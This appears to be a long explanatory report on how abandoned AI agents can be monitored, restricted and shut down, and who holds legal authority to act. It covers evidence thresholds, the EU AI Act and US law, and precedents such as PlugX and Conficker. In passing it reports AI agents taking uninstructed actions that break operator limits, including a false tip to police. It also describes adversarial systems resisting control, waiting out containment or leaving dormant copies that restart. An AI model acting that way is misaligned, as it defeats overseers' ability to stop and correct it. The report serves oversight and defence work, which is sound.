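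How quickly silence becomes informative depends on how regular the activity was. If an agent sends two emails a week on average, at random times, it has about a 14% chance of sending none in a given week, and the chance of unbroken silence takes three weeks to fall below 1%. The bicycle agent's status report is due every hour, so a few missing reports are a clear sign that something has changed. This is the main advantage of a heartbeat, although its absence does not show what changed.

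A longer silence doesn't help if the monitoring is broken. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has stopped and, independently, a 10% chance that the monitoring has failed without anyone noticing. The chance that the agent is still running and the monitoring has failed is then 5%. Months of silence can't rule out this case, even if they rule out the case where the agent is running and the monitoring works. The probability that the agent has stopped therefore cannot rise above 50/55, or about 91%, however long the observer waits.

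A test signal can remove that limit. The observer creates an event that the monitoring should detect and checks whether an alert arrives. For the bicycle agent, a researcher who has taken over its lapsed domain could send a fake status report to the server every Monday. If the report appears in the records, the server is still recording. The researcher has to label these reports, or somebody may later mistake them for evidence that the agent is still running.

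The researcher could also send a test signal to the agent itself, for example by advertising a second-hand saddle and seeing whether the agent makes an offer. An offer would show that the agent is active, even if it has moved. No offer would be weaker evidence that it is inactive, since the agent may have stopped reading that site or may not be looking for a saddle.

Ordinary scripts attack Palisade's honeypot all the time, so if the total number of attempts stopped rising, the server would probably be broken. The rise to 21 million shows that the server was still recording in early 2026, but not that its tests could still detect an agent. To check that, the researchers would have to send a current agent to the honeypot regularly and see whether it gets flagged.

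### How much evidence is enough to act

An observer rarely becomes certain, so the practical question is how likely the danger must be to justify a particular step. The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because it does damage only if the alarm is false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

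*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a stranger could start the dormant payroll agent and steal $200,000 through it. Suspending its login for a day would cost $2,000 if the alarm were false, because a few payments would be late. Suspension therefore makes sense if the probability of a real attack is above 2,000/202,000, or about 1%. Deleting the agent and its records by mistake might cost $100,000 to put right, which would raise the threshold to about 33%. A reversible step has a lower threshold because a mistake costs less.

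The connections at the start of this section show how base rates affect the decision, assuming the same costs apply. After the first test, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real, which is too low even for a suspension. After a second, independent test, the chance is about 47%, which is enough for either step. If the second test shares the first one's mistakes, the chance is only about 0.4%, which justifies neither step. An observer who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would suspend about 2,000 harmless connections.

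Having a person check each alarm is cheaper. If an hour's check costs $100 and catching a real problem would prevent a $200,000 loss, the check is worth doing whenever the chance of a real problem is above 0.05%. Checking all of the roughly 10,000 alarms from the first test would cost about $1 million and could prevent nearly $2 million in losses. But it would keep about six people busy for a year, and if Axelsson is right, they would soon pay less attention.

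Roh and colleagues tested an alternative to ignoring or blocking suspicious visitors. A program redirected all of a visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application once the visitor used a fake password, opened a decoy page or attacked a part of the site that the defenders had expected attackers to target. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX broke into 20 without it and none with it, though only 31 of its 40 runs with the defence were valid. A harmless visitor redirected by mistake would still find a working site, but their orders would not reach the real one.

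The formula applies only if acting prevents the whole loss. If suspending the payroll agent would stop only half of the theft, perhaps because some of the money has already gone, the threshold doubles to about 2%. The harm from a false alarm or a missed signal also depends on who uses the system. Taking a medical triage tool offline by mistake could leave a patient without advice at night, so even a one-hour pause may need strong evidence. A banner telling patients to call an emergency number would do less harm if the alarm were false.

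A pause meant to last one day can become permanent if nobody acts to lift it. When a company suspends a customer's account by mistake, the customer usually complains within hours, but if the programmer behind an AI agent is dead, nobody may complain. Whoever has the authority to order the pause should therefore set a date on which it ends automatically unless somebody reviews the evidence and renews it.

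## Who has authority to act on monitoring data

A researcher who takes over the bicycle agent's lapsed domain can read its hourly status reports but has no right to log in to the server and stop the agent. The hosting company owns the server, and the programmer's heirs inherit whatever rights he had to the files. In most countries, breaking into the server to stop the agent would be a crime, even if everyone later agreed that it should have been stopped.

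Acting on monitoring data can require five powers. Observing a system means recording the traces it leaves. Compelling data means forcing someone else to hand over records, such as a customer's name. Restricting a system leaves it running but cuts off something it uses, for example by freezing its wallet. Shutting it down stops the computation but leaves the files. Deleting it also removes the files, along with evidence that investigators may want later.

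### Who holds each power

The table shows the usual pattern, though national laws differ.

| Holder | Observe | Compel data | Restrict | Shut down | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Traffic and account records | No | Yes | Yes, on its own computers | Yes, within contract and law |
| Inference provider | Requests and answers, if it logs them | No | Yes | Only access to its model | Only its own records |
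| Payment issuer | Transfers | No | Can often freeze funds | No | No |
| Domain registry or registrar | Registration records | No | Can suspend or redirect a name | No | No |
| Emergency response team | What others report to it | Rarely | Mostly by request | No | No |
| Regulator | What it inspects | Yes, within its field | Yes, by order | Sometimes, by order | Sometimes, by order |
| Court | What the parties present | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

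Private companies get their authority from contracts and from owning the equipment. A hosting company doesn't need a court order to suspend a server that breaks its terms of service, so it can act within minutes. But it has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

Only the hosting company could stop everything on the bicycle agent's server at once. If the inference provider closed the model account or an issuer froze the wallet, the effect would be the same as if that account or wallet had run out of money. Losing the domain name would only stop the status reports.

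Some companies now have a duty to act. Since April 2024, ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, has required registrars and registries to respond to solid evidence that someone is using a name for malware, phishing or similar abuse. Sending too many emails would not qualify by itself. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers of dollar-backed digital currencies to be able to freeze them on a lawful order.

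A computer emergency response team collects reports, warns victims and coordinates repairs, but usually cannot order a private company to do anything. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which does this work nationally, can subpoena an internet provider, but only to learn who owns vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure. It can then warn the owner, but it cannot access the equipment to repair it.

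Sometimes a person has full authority to act without knowing it. The executor of the programmer's estate can probably close the hosting account with a letter and a death certificate. A liquidator can do the same for a bankrupt company. In England, whatever a dissolved company still owned generally passes to the Crown, which may decline to keep it. Finding the heir or liquidator is cheaper than going to court, so it makes sense to try that first unless the danger is urgent.

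### PlugX, a worm without a controller

The most instructive precedent is PlugX, malware that gives intruders remote control of Windows computers. One version is a worm that spreads by itself on USB sticks. The US Justice Department attributes the worm to a hacking group paid by the Chinese government. The group appears to have abandoned the internet address it used to control the worm, but infected computers kept contacting that address.

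In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia obtained the address from a hosting company for $7 and turned it into a sinkhole. Over six months, about 2.5 million different internet addresses in more than 170 countries connected to it, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The worm sends no unique identifier, so Sekoia could not count the infected computers exactly.

Sekoia could also have removed the PlugX worm from many of the infected computers. The worm has a self-delete command, which whoever controls the address it contacts can send. But Sekoia would have been sending commands to strangers' computers without the owners' consent. The command also doesn't clean infected USB sticks, which could reinfect the computer. A more thorough program can clean a stick, but it has to change files that may belong to somebody else. Sekoia offered its data and cleaning methods to national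 authorities and left each country to decide, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection".

In France, the Paris prosecutor opened a criminal investigation, and on 18 July 2024 the gendarmerie's digital crime unit began removing the PlugX worm with Sekoia's help. In the United States, the Justice Department obtained nine warrants from the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The department said the FBI had tested the removal commands beforehand and that the commands collected no content from the computers. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

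According to an FBI affidavit, at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. That is over ten times the number of computers the FBI cleaned, but IP addresses are a poor guide to the number of computers, and some infected machines were probably off during the operation.

Authority to act was much scarcer than data. Sekoia later counted 34 countries that had asked for its records and ten that had carried out disinfection. In the other countries, observers knew about infected addresses that nobody had permission to clean.

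An abandoned AI agent would be harder to deal with for two reasons. PlugX had a built-in delete command, but most agents have nothing comparable that an outsider could use. Taking over the bicycle agent's domain would not let anyone send it instructions. The American legal route is also narrow. A federal rule lets a judge issue a single warrant for remote access to computers in five or more judicial districts if a crime has damaged them. The programmer rented his server lawfully, so the rule wouldn't apply. Investigators who suspected another crime could obtain an ordinary warrant and serve it on the hosting company, but if the agent is only a nuisance, they may have no grounds for one.

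### The EU AI Act when the provider is gone

The EU AI Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. The Act's main duties fall on these people and organisations, so a duty can go unmet when nobody is left to perform it.

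| Duty for high-risk systems | Who has it | If that party no longer exists |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (post-market monitoring) | Provider | Nobody inherits the duty, though a deployer must still monitor its own use |
| Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone may have died and 2 for widespread incidents or disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | A deployer that cannot reach the provider has to report instead |
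| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Provider | The authorities can order other operators to act, or restrict the system themselves |

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the medical triage tool sends a patient to the closed emergency unit and the patient dies, the death would probably qualify, but nobody has to report it because the tool's maker and the clinic are both gone.

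A relative could still complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The authority can demand documents, test the system and, under certain conditions, inspect its source code, but only if somebody still has these materials. If a system presents a risk, the authority can order an operator to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. If nobody complies, the authority can ban the system from the national market.

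Because a ban does not itself switch a system off, the authority also needs the powers in a general EU product regulation from 2019, which covers AI systems too. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else will work, the authority can require a warning on a website or the removal of content. If that fails, it can order internet companies to restrict access to the site. Such an order is probably the most useful EU power against a system without an operator, because it can go to a hosting company that still exists. It would work for the triage tool, which people reach through a website, but perhaps not for an agent that has no public page.

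Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. Post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting concern high-risk systems, so in practice these duties will not apply until those dates.

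The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply, but by a later deadline. The exemption matters especially for abandoned systems because nobody is likely to redesign them. If a private company releases a system in 2027 and closes before December, for example, these duties may never apply to it. The authority could still act against the system if it were dangerous.

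Someone who steps in to fix an abandoned system may take on much more responsibility than they intended, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act, with all the provider's duties. A charity that rebuilt how the triage tool assesses symptoms would probably take on those duties, though it probably wouldn't if it only corrected an address. The rule protects patients from careless changes, but it also gives potential stewards a reason to leave the system alone.

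Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The bicycle agent almost certainly isn't high-risk. They also argue that the Act relies on clear roles and fairly stable risks, while responsibility for an agent is often spread among a model provider, a system provider and a deployer. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and they think this division could delay intervention. If one of these companies has closed, the remaining ones can more easily claim it was responsible.

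The European Commission can require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose models behind many agents. If a model's weights have already been released, such an order would mainly remove the official download page.

### US law without an AI shutdown authority

US law gives no federal agency a general power to switch off a dangerous AI system. Authorities have to use laws on crime, fraud or consumer protection, each of which requires different evidence.

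Obtaining data by legal order is often the easiest step, because the order goes to a company instead of the missing operator. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can get basic customer details from a communications or storage company with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of stored files and messages. They can also require the company to preserve records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek an order. These powers still apply if the customer has died. The Act may not cover every inference provider, because Congress wrote it in 1986 for email and remote storage.

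Prosecutors can ask a court for a warrant or an injunction to restrict or shut down a system. In 2011, a federal court let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send a command that stopped the malware from running. The FBI later got owners' written consent before removing the malware. The stop command was easier to justify than removal because it was temporary, while removal permanently changed the owners' files.

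Courts have also allowed notice to be given to a defendant that has no office. In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, an online organisation run by token-holder vote. The Commission served the lawsuit through the help chat on the organisation's website and a post in its forum. The court also wanted notice to go to identifiable token holders. Nobody defended the case, and in 2023 the court ordered a penalty of $643,542 and the closure of the website. The bicycle agent has no token holders and no help chat, so a court would have to decide whether an email to the agent itself counted as notice to anyone.

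The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models in consumer cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos. That remedy works only if the company can find and destroy every copy. If the company has closed, the FTC would have to reach whoever holds its files.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state emergency office, normally within 15 days. Members of the public can also submit reports, which would help if the developer had disappeared. But receiving a report doesn't give the office authority to stop the model.

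### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) groups the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

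The document mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those who deploy them. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

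Two of the abandoned systems described earlier would fall outside this definition. The bicycle agent still follows its dead programmer's instructions, so it would not cause a control incident however long it ran. If a stranger started the payroll agent and told it to redirect salaries, the agent would be following an attacker's instructions. Both cases may still require a response, but under ordinary security rules.

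A dissolved company cannot take any of the steps that The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends after an incident. The operator should automatically stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke any credentials they accessed and close the routes through which they might restart. It should also notify anyone whose systems the agents compromised. Before restarting the agents, it should check that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, and senior leaders have to accept the remaining risk.

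One recommendation could still help if the operator disappears. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for misbehaviour. Losing the operator is in effect a permanent monitor outage. Software that stops the agent whenever monitoring fails will do so even after the company closes, but a policy that only tells staff whom to call will stop working once the staff are gone.

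The practices offer less to victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga estimated that four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and an Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Mitiga sells incident-response services, so its co-founder has a reason to stress the gap. But if an operator with staff and logs can take 84 days to warn a victim, the victim of an abandoned agent cannot count on a warning at all.

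The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter in lawsuits. They do not settle who is responsible after the operator has gone. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice published on 2 November, still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

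### Automatic breakers and authorised escalation

According to MeriTalk, participants in that workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Software may therefore have to begin the response before anyone with authority has read the alert.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes two ways of responding. A circuit-breaker is an automatic stop that someone installs in advance and can reset quickly. US stock exchanges use one that normally halts trading for 15 minutes when a major share index falls 7% in a day. Escalation is a series of increasingly severe steps. Each step requires approval from a higher authority and stays in force until someone verifies that the danger has passed.

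Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as agents reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Breaking the connection stops the process. He recommends escalation for adversarial systems, which resist control, because they may adapt to the first measure or wait for people to lift it.

He also divides the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre and include automatic kill switches and the isolation of particular systems. Class 1 measures might shut down networks or computing across a region. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher generally rules out circuit-breakers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, and he requires very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level for measures in that class.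 His framework is about catastrophes, so the bicycle and payroll agents would need Class 0 measures at most, and suspending an account would usually be enough.

Outsiders have difficulty sorting incidents by intent. The moderator of the German wiki saw thousands of coordinated posts but could not know whether the agents were resisting control or doing an assigned task badly. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and accepts that some cases overlap. It may be safer for an outsider to choose the first measure by how reversible it is, and to consider intent after the agent has stopped.

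A circuit-breaker also works differently without an operator, because nobody is there to reset it. This is an advantage with the bicycle agent. If the inference provider had required a person to confirm the account every 30 days, the agent would have lost access to its model in April, without any investigation. But the same rule would cut patients off from the triage tool. Gruetzemacher wants breakers to fail safe, so that a broken breaker disconnects the system. Disconnecting the triage tool is safe only if patients still see the emergency number.

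A sensible arrangement combines both methods. Software could impose a short, reversible pause, and a named official would have to approve anything longer. Under the cost-based threshold, such a pause needs less evidence than a permanent step. The pause has to cover the agent's access as well as its computer. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that uses several connected services. Participants in NIST's workshop called for containment based on the agent's permissions, which for the payroll agent would mean revoking its login to the payroll service.

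Lifting restrictions too early can undo their effect. Gruetzemacher warns that a system may leave dormant copies that restart when containment ends, and suggests restarting computers in a diagnostic "safe mode" until someone has confirmed the threat is gone. For an ordinary abandoned agent, the equivalent is finding backups, scheduled tasks and unused credentials before reopening the account.

### When no single party controls the infrastructure

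Tornado Cash shows how the loss of control can remove a legal power. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix digital currency from many people to hide its origin. Its developers gave up their ability to change or stop the core programs. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, barring Americans from using it.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning unchangeable programs that nobody can own or control. The sanctions law covered property, and the judges held that such programs are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the programs had kept running throughout. The court interpreted only one statute, so other laws may still apply to such programs, but the ruling gives regulators a reason to act while somebody still has control.

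Authorities can still act against the people and companies around an uncontrollable agent, as Hu and Fangting noted of blockchain agents. A court can order a website to remove the agent's public interface. If the agent has copied itself to several hosting companies, each can shut down the copy on its own computers. These measures may not stop the agent, but they raise the takedown rate and reduce its income, and an outsider can measure both effects.

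Timing matters if the copies can reproduce. In the earlier birth-death example, ten copies would probably last indefinitely, but a single copy's line would probably die out. So if nine of ten hosting companies shut down their copies on the same day, the system may disappear even if the tenth ignores the request. If the companies act one by one over several weeks, new copies can replace the old ones. An emergency response team can therefore help a great deal by setting a common date, even if it can't order the companies to act.

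### Seizing assets and legal personality

Someone harmed by an abandoned agent may want compensation as well as an end to the harm, and the agent's wallet is an obvious source. US law lets the government bring a forfeiture case with the property itself as the defendant, as in *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*, so no operator has to appear. The government has to notify known potential claimants and publish a notice, and anyone with a claim can contest the seizure.

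But the government must connect the property to a crime or another violation that permits forfeiture, so it could not take the bicycle agent's wallet just because the programmer has died. It also needs the wallet's secret key or help from a company that can freeze or transfer the money. Victims don't automatically receive what the government seizes.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from several companies in the supply chain. If the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist, member states may use compensation schemes but don't have to create them, so a victim's chance of payment could depend on the country.

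Some lawyers and legislators have proposed giving AI systems limited legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued in its own name. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they cause. By 2020, it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

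Companies may already offer a partial substitute. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that a person could form a US limited liability company, write an agreement that made it follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Under a model statute, limited liability companies dissolve after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that a carefully written agreement could avoid this. Wyoming's 2021 law on blockchain organisations dissolves one that takes no action for a year, but that rule would not cover an agent that keeps acting after its owners have left.

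Legal personality would give victims a defendant, and a court could appoint somebody to manage the agent's property or wind it up. But legal personality might also protect the agent's creators. A developer could put the agent in a company with $500, let it cause $200,000 in losses, and tell victims to sue the company. An agent without money would have little to lose from a judgment.

Most of the benefit of legal personality seems available without granting AI systems rights. Before letting an agent hold money, a hosting company or regulator could require insurance, a person who accepts legal documents, and the second contact suggested earlier for registries. The insurer would have its own reason to check that these people still exist. Neither this approach nor legal personality would cover agents whose creators avoid registration.

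### Wrongful shutdown

Authorities can also stop a system that people need. In June 2014, a US court allowed Microsoft to take control of more than 20 domain names belonging to No-IP, a company that provides internet addresses to home and business computers, because criminals were using some of them. The court approved the seizure before No-IP could respond. Microsoft meant to let legitimate traffic through, but a technical error blocked much of it, and No-IP said millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. Microsoft returned the names within days and later settled with the company.

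No-IP could complain because it was an operating business with lawyers. The triage tool's patients would be in a weaker position. EU product rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority restricts its product, although in an emergency the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The right to respond protects nobody if the company has dissolved. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to explain many restrictions to the affected customer if they have contact details, but in the bicycle agent's case the explanation would go to the mailbox of a man who has died.

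Notice should therefore reach the users as well. A health authority that wants to close the triage tool could put a banner on the tool's front page, tell local doctors and name an office that accepts objections. If the tool is sending heart patients to a locked building, the authority should stop the advice at once and give this notice afterwards. If it only gives outdated opening hours for pharmacies, a week's notice would do less harm than a sudden closure.

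Users also need a way to appeal orders themselves, because the absent owner won't. In many legal systems, a person who is not the direct target of an order has to show that it affects them personally before a court will hear the case. A patient who uses the tool regularly might be able to show this, but someone who would have found it next month could not. An independent reviewer could represent such people and check that the evidence justified each extension. Suspending the service and keeping its files, instead of deleting both, allows the service to be restored if an appeal succeeds.

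Compensation for a mistaken shutdown is less certain. Hosting companies usually limit what they owe paying customers, and people who use a free tool may have no contract with anyone. The law often protects governments from liability for decisions made in good faith, particularly in an emergency. A small fund, paid for by fees on agent registrations or hosting, could cover direct losses from mistaken shutdowns without requiring victims to prove negligence. A hosting company that followed an authority's written request should not have to pay for those losses. If acting on a false alarm became too expensive, companies might wait for a court order even when delay was dangerous.

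An order that is lawful in one country may also affect people in another. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a large malware network, and German police supplied a module that removed the malware from computers around the world on 25 April. American authorities stressed that foreign police, not FBI agents, had changed the files on servers outside the United States. Gruetzemacher accepts that stopping a system spread across borders will require countries either to coordinate or to violate other countries' sovereignty.

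Authorities can obtain records from abroad more easily than they can control foreign computers. Since August 2026, EU rules have let criminal investigators in one member state send an order directly to a service provider in another, which normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The US CLOUD Act requires American providers to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad. Neither law authorises police to switch off a foreign server. If the triage tool runs in France but has patients in Belgium, the Belgian authority can quickly restrict access at home and ask its French counterpart to deal with the server. Patients in both countries should receive the same warning, since a Belgian block would not stop French patients from following the old advice.

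## Organising a watch that lasts for years

An official may need only an afternoon to persuade a hosting company to pause an agent, but checking for the next ten years that nobody has restarted it is harder. The person who does the checks may change jobs, or the grant that pays for them may end. A steward, the person or body that takes over the duty to watch a system after its operator has gone, has a much easier job if the operator prepared for it.

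### Preparing before the operator leaves

The easiest safeguard is access that expires automatically. The Help Net Security column on retiring agents recommends a separate short-lived credential for each action, so that none are left to revoke when an agent stops. If the payroll agent's login had expired every 90 days unless a manager renewed it, the leaked web address would have been harmless long before anyone found it.

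Expiry works best when agents don't share keys. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key, which also makes it clear which agent is running up charges. He has used a separate program that stores the keys and grants access on request, so the agent never has them. Will Pocknell of Insight, a technology services company, warns that a less visible form of access can remain after an agent is gone, through a setting that lets one company's systems accept logins from another's.

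The column also calls for every agent to have a named owner and a review date from its first day. One name is not enough, because the owner may leave or die. The second contact suggested earlier for registries has to agree to the role and have the means to stop the agent. Otherwise, the programmer's sister might first learn about the bicycle agent when a stranger complains.

A successor also needs a list of what depends on the agent. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, another technology services company, recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity and mapping who uses it, what starts it and which other agents it deals with. Sixty days is too short for an agent that runs once a quarter. Thirteen months would cover both quarterly and yearly jobs. The list should include unfinished work, such as a job scheduled for next week or a task half passed to another agent. Some of this work is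 more urgent than the rest, since there may be only minutes to stop a payment but no hurry to delete a draft letter.

The specialists differ on how much of an agent to keep. Bourgault would deactivate it without fully removing it, and archive its prompts, reference articles and limits so that the firm can restore it quickly. Pocknell describes a clean-up so thorough that it is almost as if the agent had never existed. The archive is far more useful to a steward, who needs the old logs and test results as a baseline. But an archived agent with working keys is only dormant, so the firm should keep the records and cancel every credential.

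Finally, the shutdown needs a rehearsal. Once a year, the successor could try to stop the agent using only the written instructions, while a colleague checks that the credentials no longer work. If the successor has to call the person who built the agent, the instructions need rewriting.

### What EU law requires when a company closes

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, including signed test reports, for ten years after the system reaches the market. If the provider or its EU representative goes bankrupt or stops operating before then, the member state where it was based must set the conditions under which the documents stay available to the authorities.

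The Act doesn't specify who stores the files or who pays, so member states may arrange this differently. The ten years run from the date of sale or first use, so the duty can end while people are still using the system. Article 18 leaves out most of what an investigator would need to explain a particular decision. Articles 19 and 26 cover the automatic logs and generally require keeping them for a minimum of only six months. All these duties begin only when the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply.

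The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, applies in full from 11 December 2027. Under Article 13(23), a manufacturer that ceases operations, and so can no longer meet its duties, must inform the market surveillance authorities and, as far as it can, users before it closes. Importers and distributors who learn that a manufacturer has closed must do the same.

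If the rule had covered Moxie, Embodied would have had to warn an authority as well as the parents. The duty ends with that warning, so nobody has to take over the security updates, and fining a company that has dissolved achieves nothing. The notice would still save a steward a lot of work, because it establishes in advance, and with a date, that the operator is leaving. The Act covers products rather than stand-alone online services, so it would probably not apply to the triage tool's website. It also would not apply to the payroll agent, which the firm built for itself and never sold.

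### Conficker

The best-documented long watch over abandoned software concerns Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, infected computers tried to reach 250 new domain names, which the worm generated by a formula. Defenders had to block all of them, because the worm's author could send instructions to millions of machines by registering just one.

An earlier attempt at this had failed. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the security firm FireEye registered domain names before the controllers of Srizbi, a network of spam-sending computers, could do so. After about two weeks the cost became too high for FireEye to continue, and the controllers regained their network.

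The Rendon Group, a consultancy, wrote its review for the US Department of Homeland Security after interviewing 15 members of the Conficker Working Group. The review doesn't gloss over the group's failures, even though members commented on the draft. Several of them insisted that it be frank about those failures.

The group formed in early 2009 and included Microsoft, ICANN, the companies that run domain endings such as .com and .biz, China's domain registry, antivirus makers, researchers at Georgia Tech, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected computers. ICANN waived its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before, and most registrars charged nothing. The group pointed the names at six sinkholes and stored the data at Georgia Tech, because competing companies accepted a university as neutral.

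The author responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 national and other endings. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and most did. But in March, human error left a few of the older version's names unregistered, which helped nearly a million computers switch to the new version. The author's last known update came on 8 April, when some machines began installing fake antivirus software.

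### How long the infections lasted

Sinkholes continued to log machines infected with the Conficker worm after its author had abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed the logs from February 2009 to September 2014 in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. The logs for 2009 alone contained 223 million internet addresses. Such totals greatly overstate the number of computers, so the researchers counted addresses hour by hour and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years.

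People seemed to clean up infected machines even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP. Several countries had set up national centres to notify the owners of infected machines, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on Conficker. That finding may be slightly unfair to the German centre, whose staff said that much of the country's response came before it opened in 2010. The researchers suggest that the decline may also have been slow because some internet providers considered a neutralised worm too harmless to bother customers about. If so, blocking the domain names so well reduced the pressure to clean the machines and made the watch longer.

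CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security firm Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017. One computer can be infected several times in a year, so this count doesn't necessarily mean that the worm had recovered. According to *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a specialist in industrial security, it is not uncommon to find 10 to 70 different worms on an old industrial network. Many are on machines too old for modern security software and too important to switch off.

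### What the group said about money and authority

When the Rendon Group asked members what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. Members never started one task, on the worm's encryption, because it would have taken at least six months and they didn't expect the group to last that long. They had asked as early as February 2009 when the work would end, but had not settled on an answer. Most national registries agreed to keep blocking domain names until the end of that year, and some then said they would stop helping against the worm's newer version.

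Most members were volunteers, and many had other full-time jobs. They reported burnout, and one said "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Another said that tasks lasting more than a few days got lost, which is a serious problem for a watch because almost all of its tasks last longer than that. The review recommends hiring two or three people to manage the volunteers and keep track of details, and no interviewee asked for more than five.

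The group also took down suspicious websites without any regulator overseeing it. A few belonged to legitimate owners, who got them back promptly after complaining. US government agencies received the group's information but, according to most members who raised the subject, gave little in return. Members considered it their biggest failure that they could not clean infected computers, which they had no authority to do. In the United States, the warrants later used against PlugX provided such authority.

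### The steward's work

A steward can write down a routine at the start instead of inventing one along the way, as Conficker's defenders had to. The routine should begin with a register that lists, for each system, the evidence that the operator has gone, the access the system still has, a dated baseline, contacts at the companies that could stop it, and the date of the next review. The public part of the register should contain little more than each system's name and status, because a list of dormant agents with working passwords would be useful to a thief.

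| System | Review | What prompts a closer look | When the watch can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent, once the firm has blocked outside requests | Monthly | Any use of its login | The payroll service has cancelled the login and the firm has deleted the agent |
| Triage tool | Weekly | A wrong answer to a test case, or a change at a local hospital | The site is offline and nobody can restart it |
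| Bicycle agent | Every six months | A payment into its wallet, a new server or a complaint | The hosting company confirms that it deleted the disk and has no backup |
| Small model with released weights | Yearly | A jump in downloads or a new attack program built on it | Probably never, but an automatic count may be enough |

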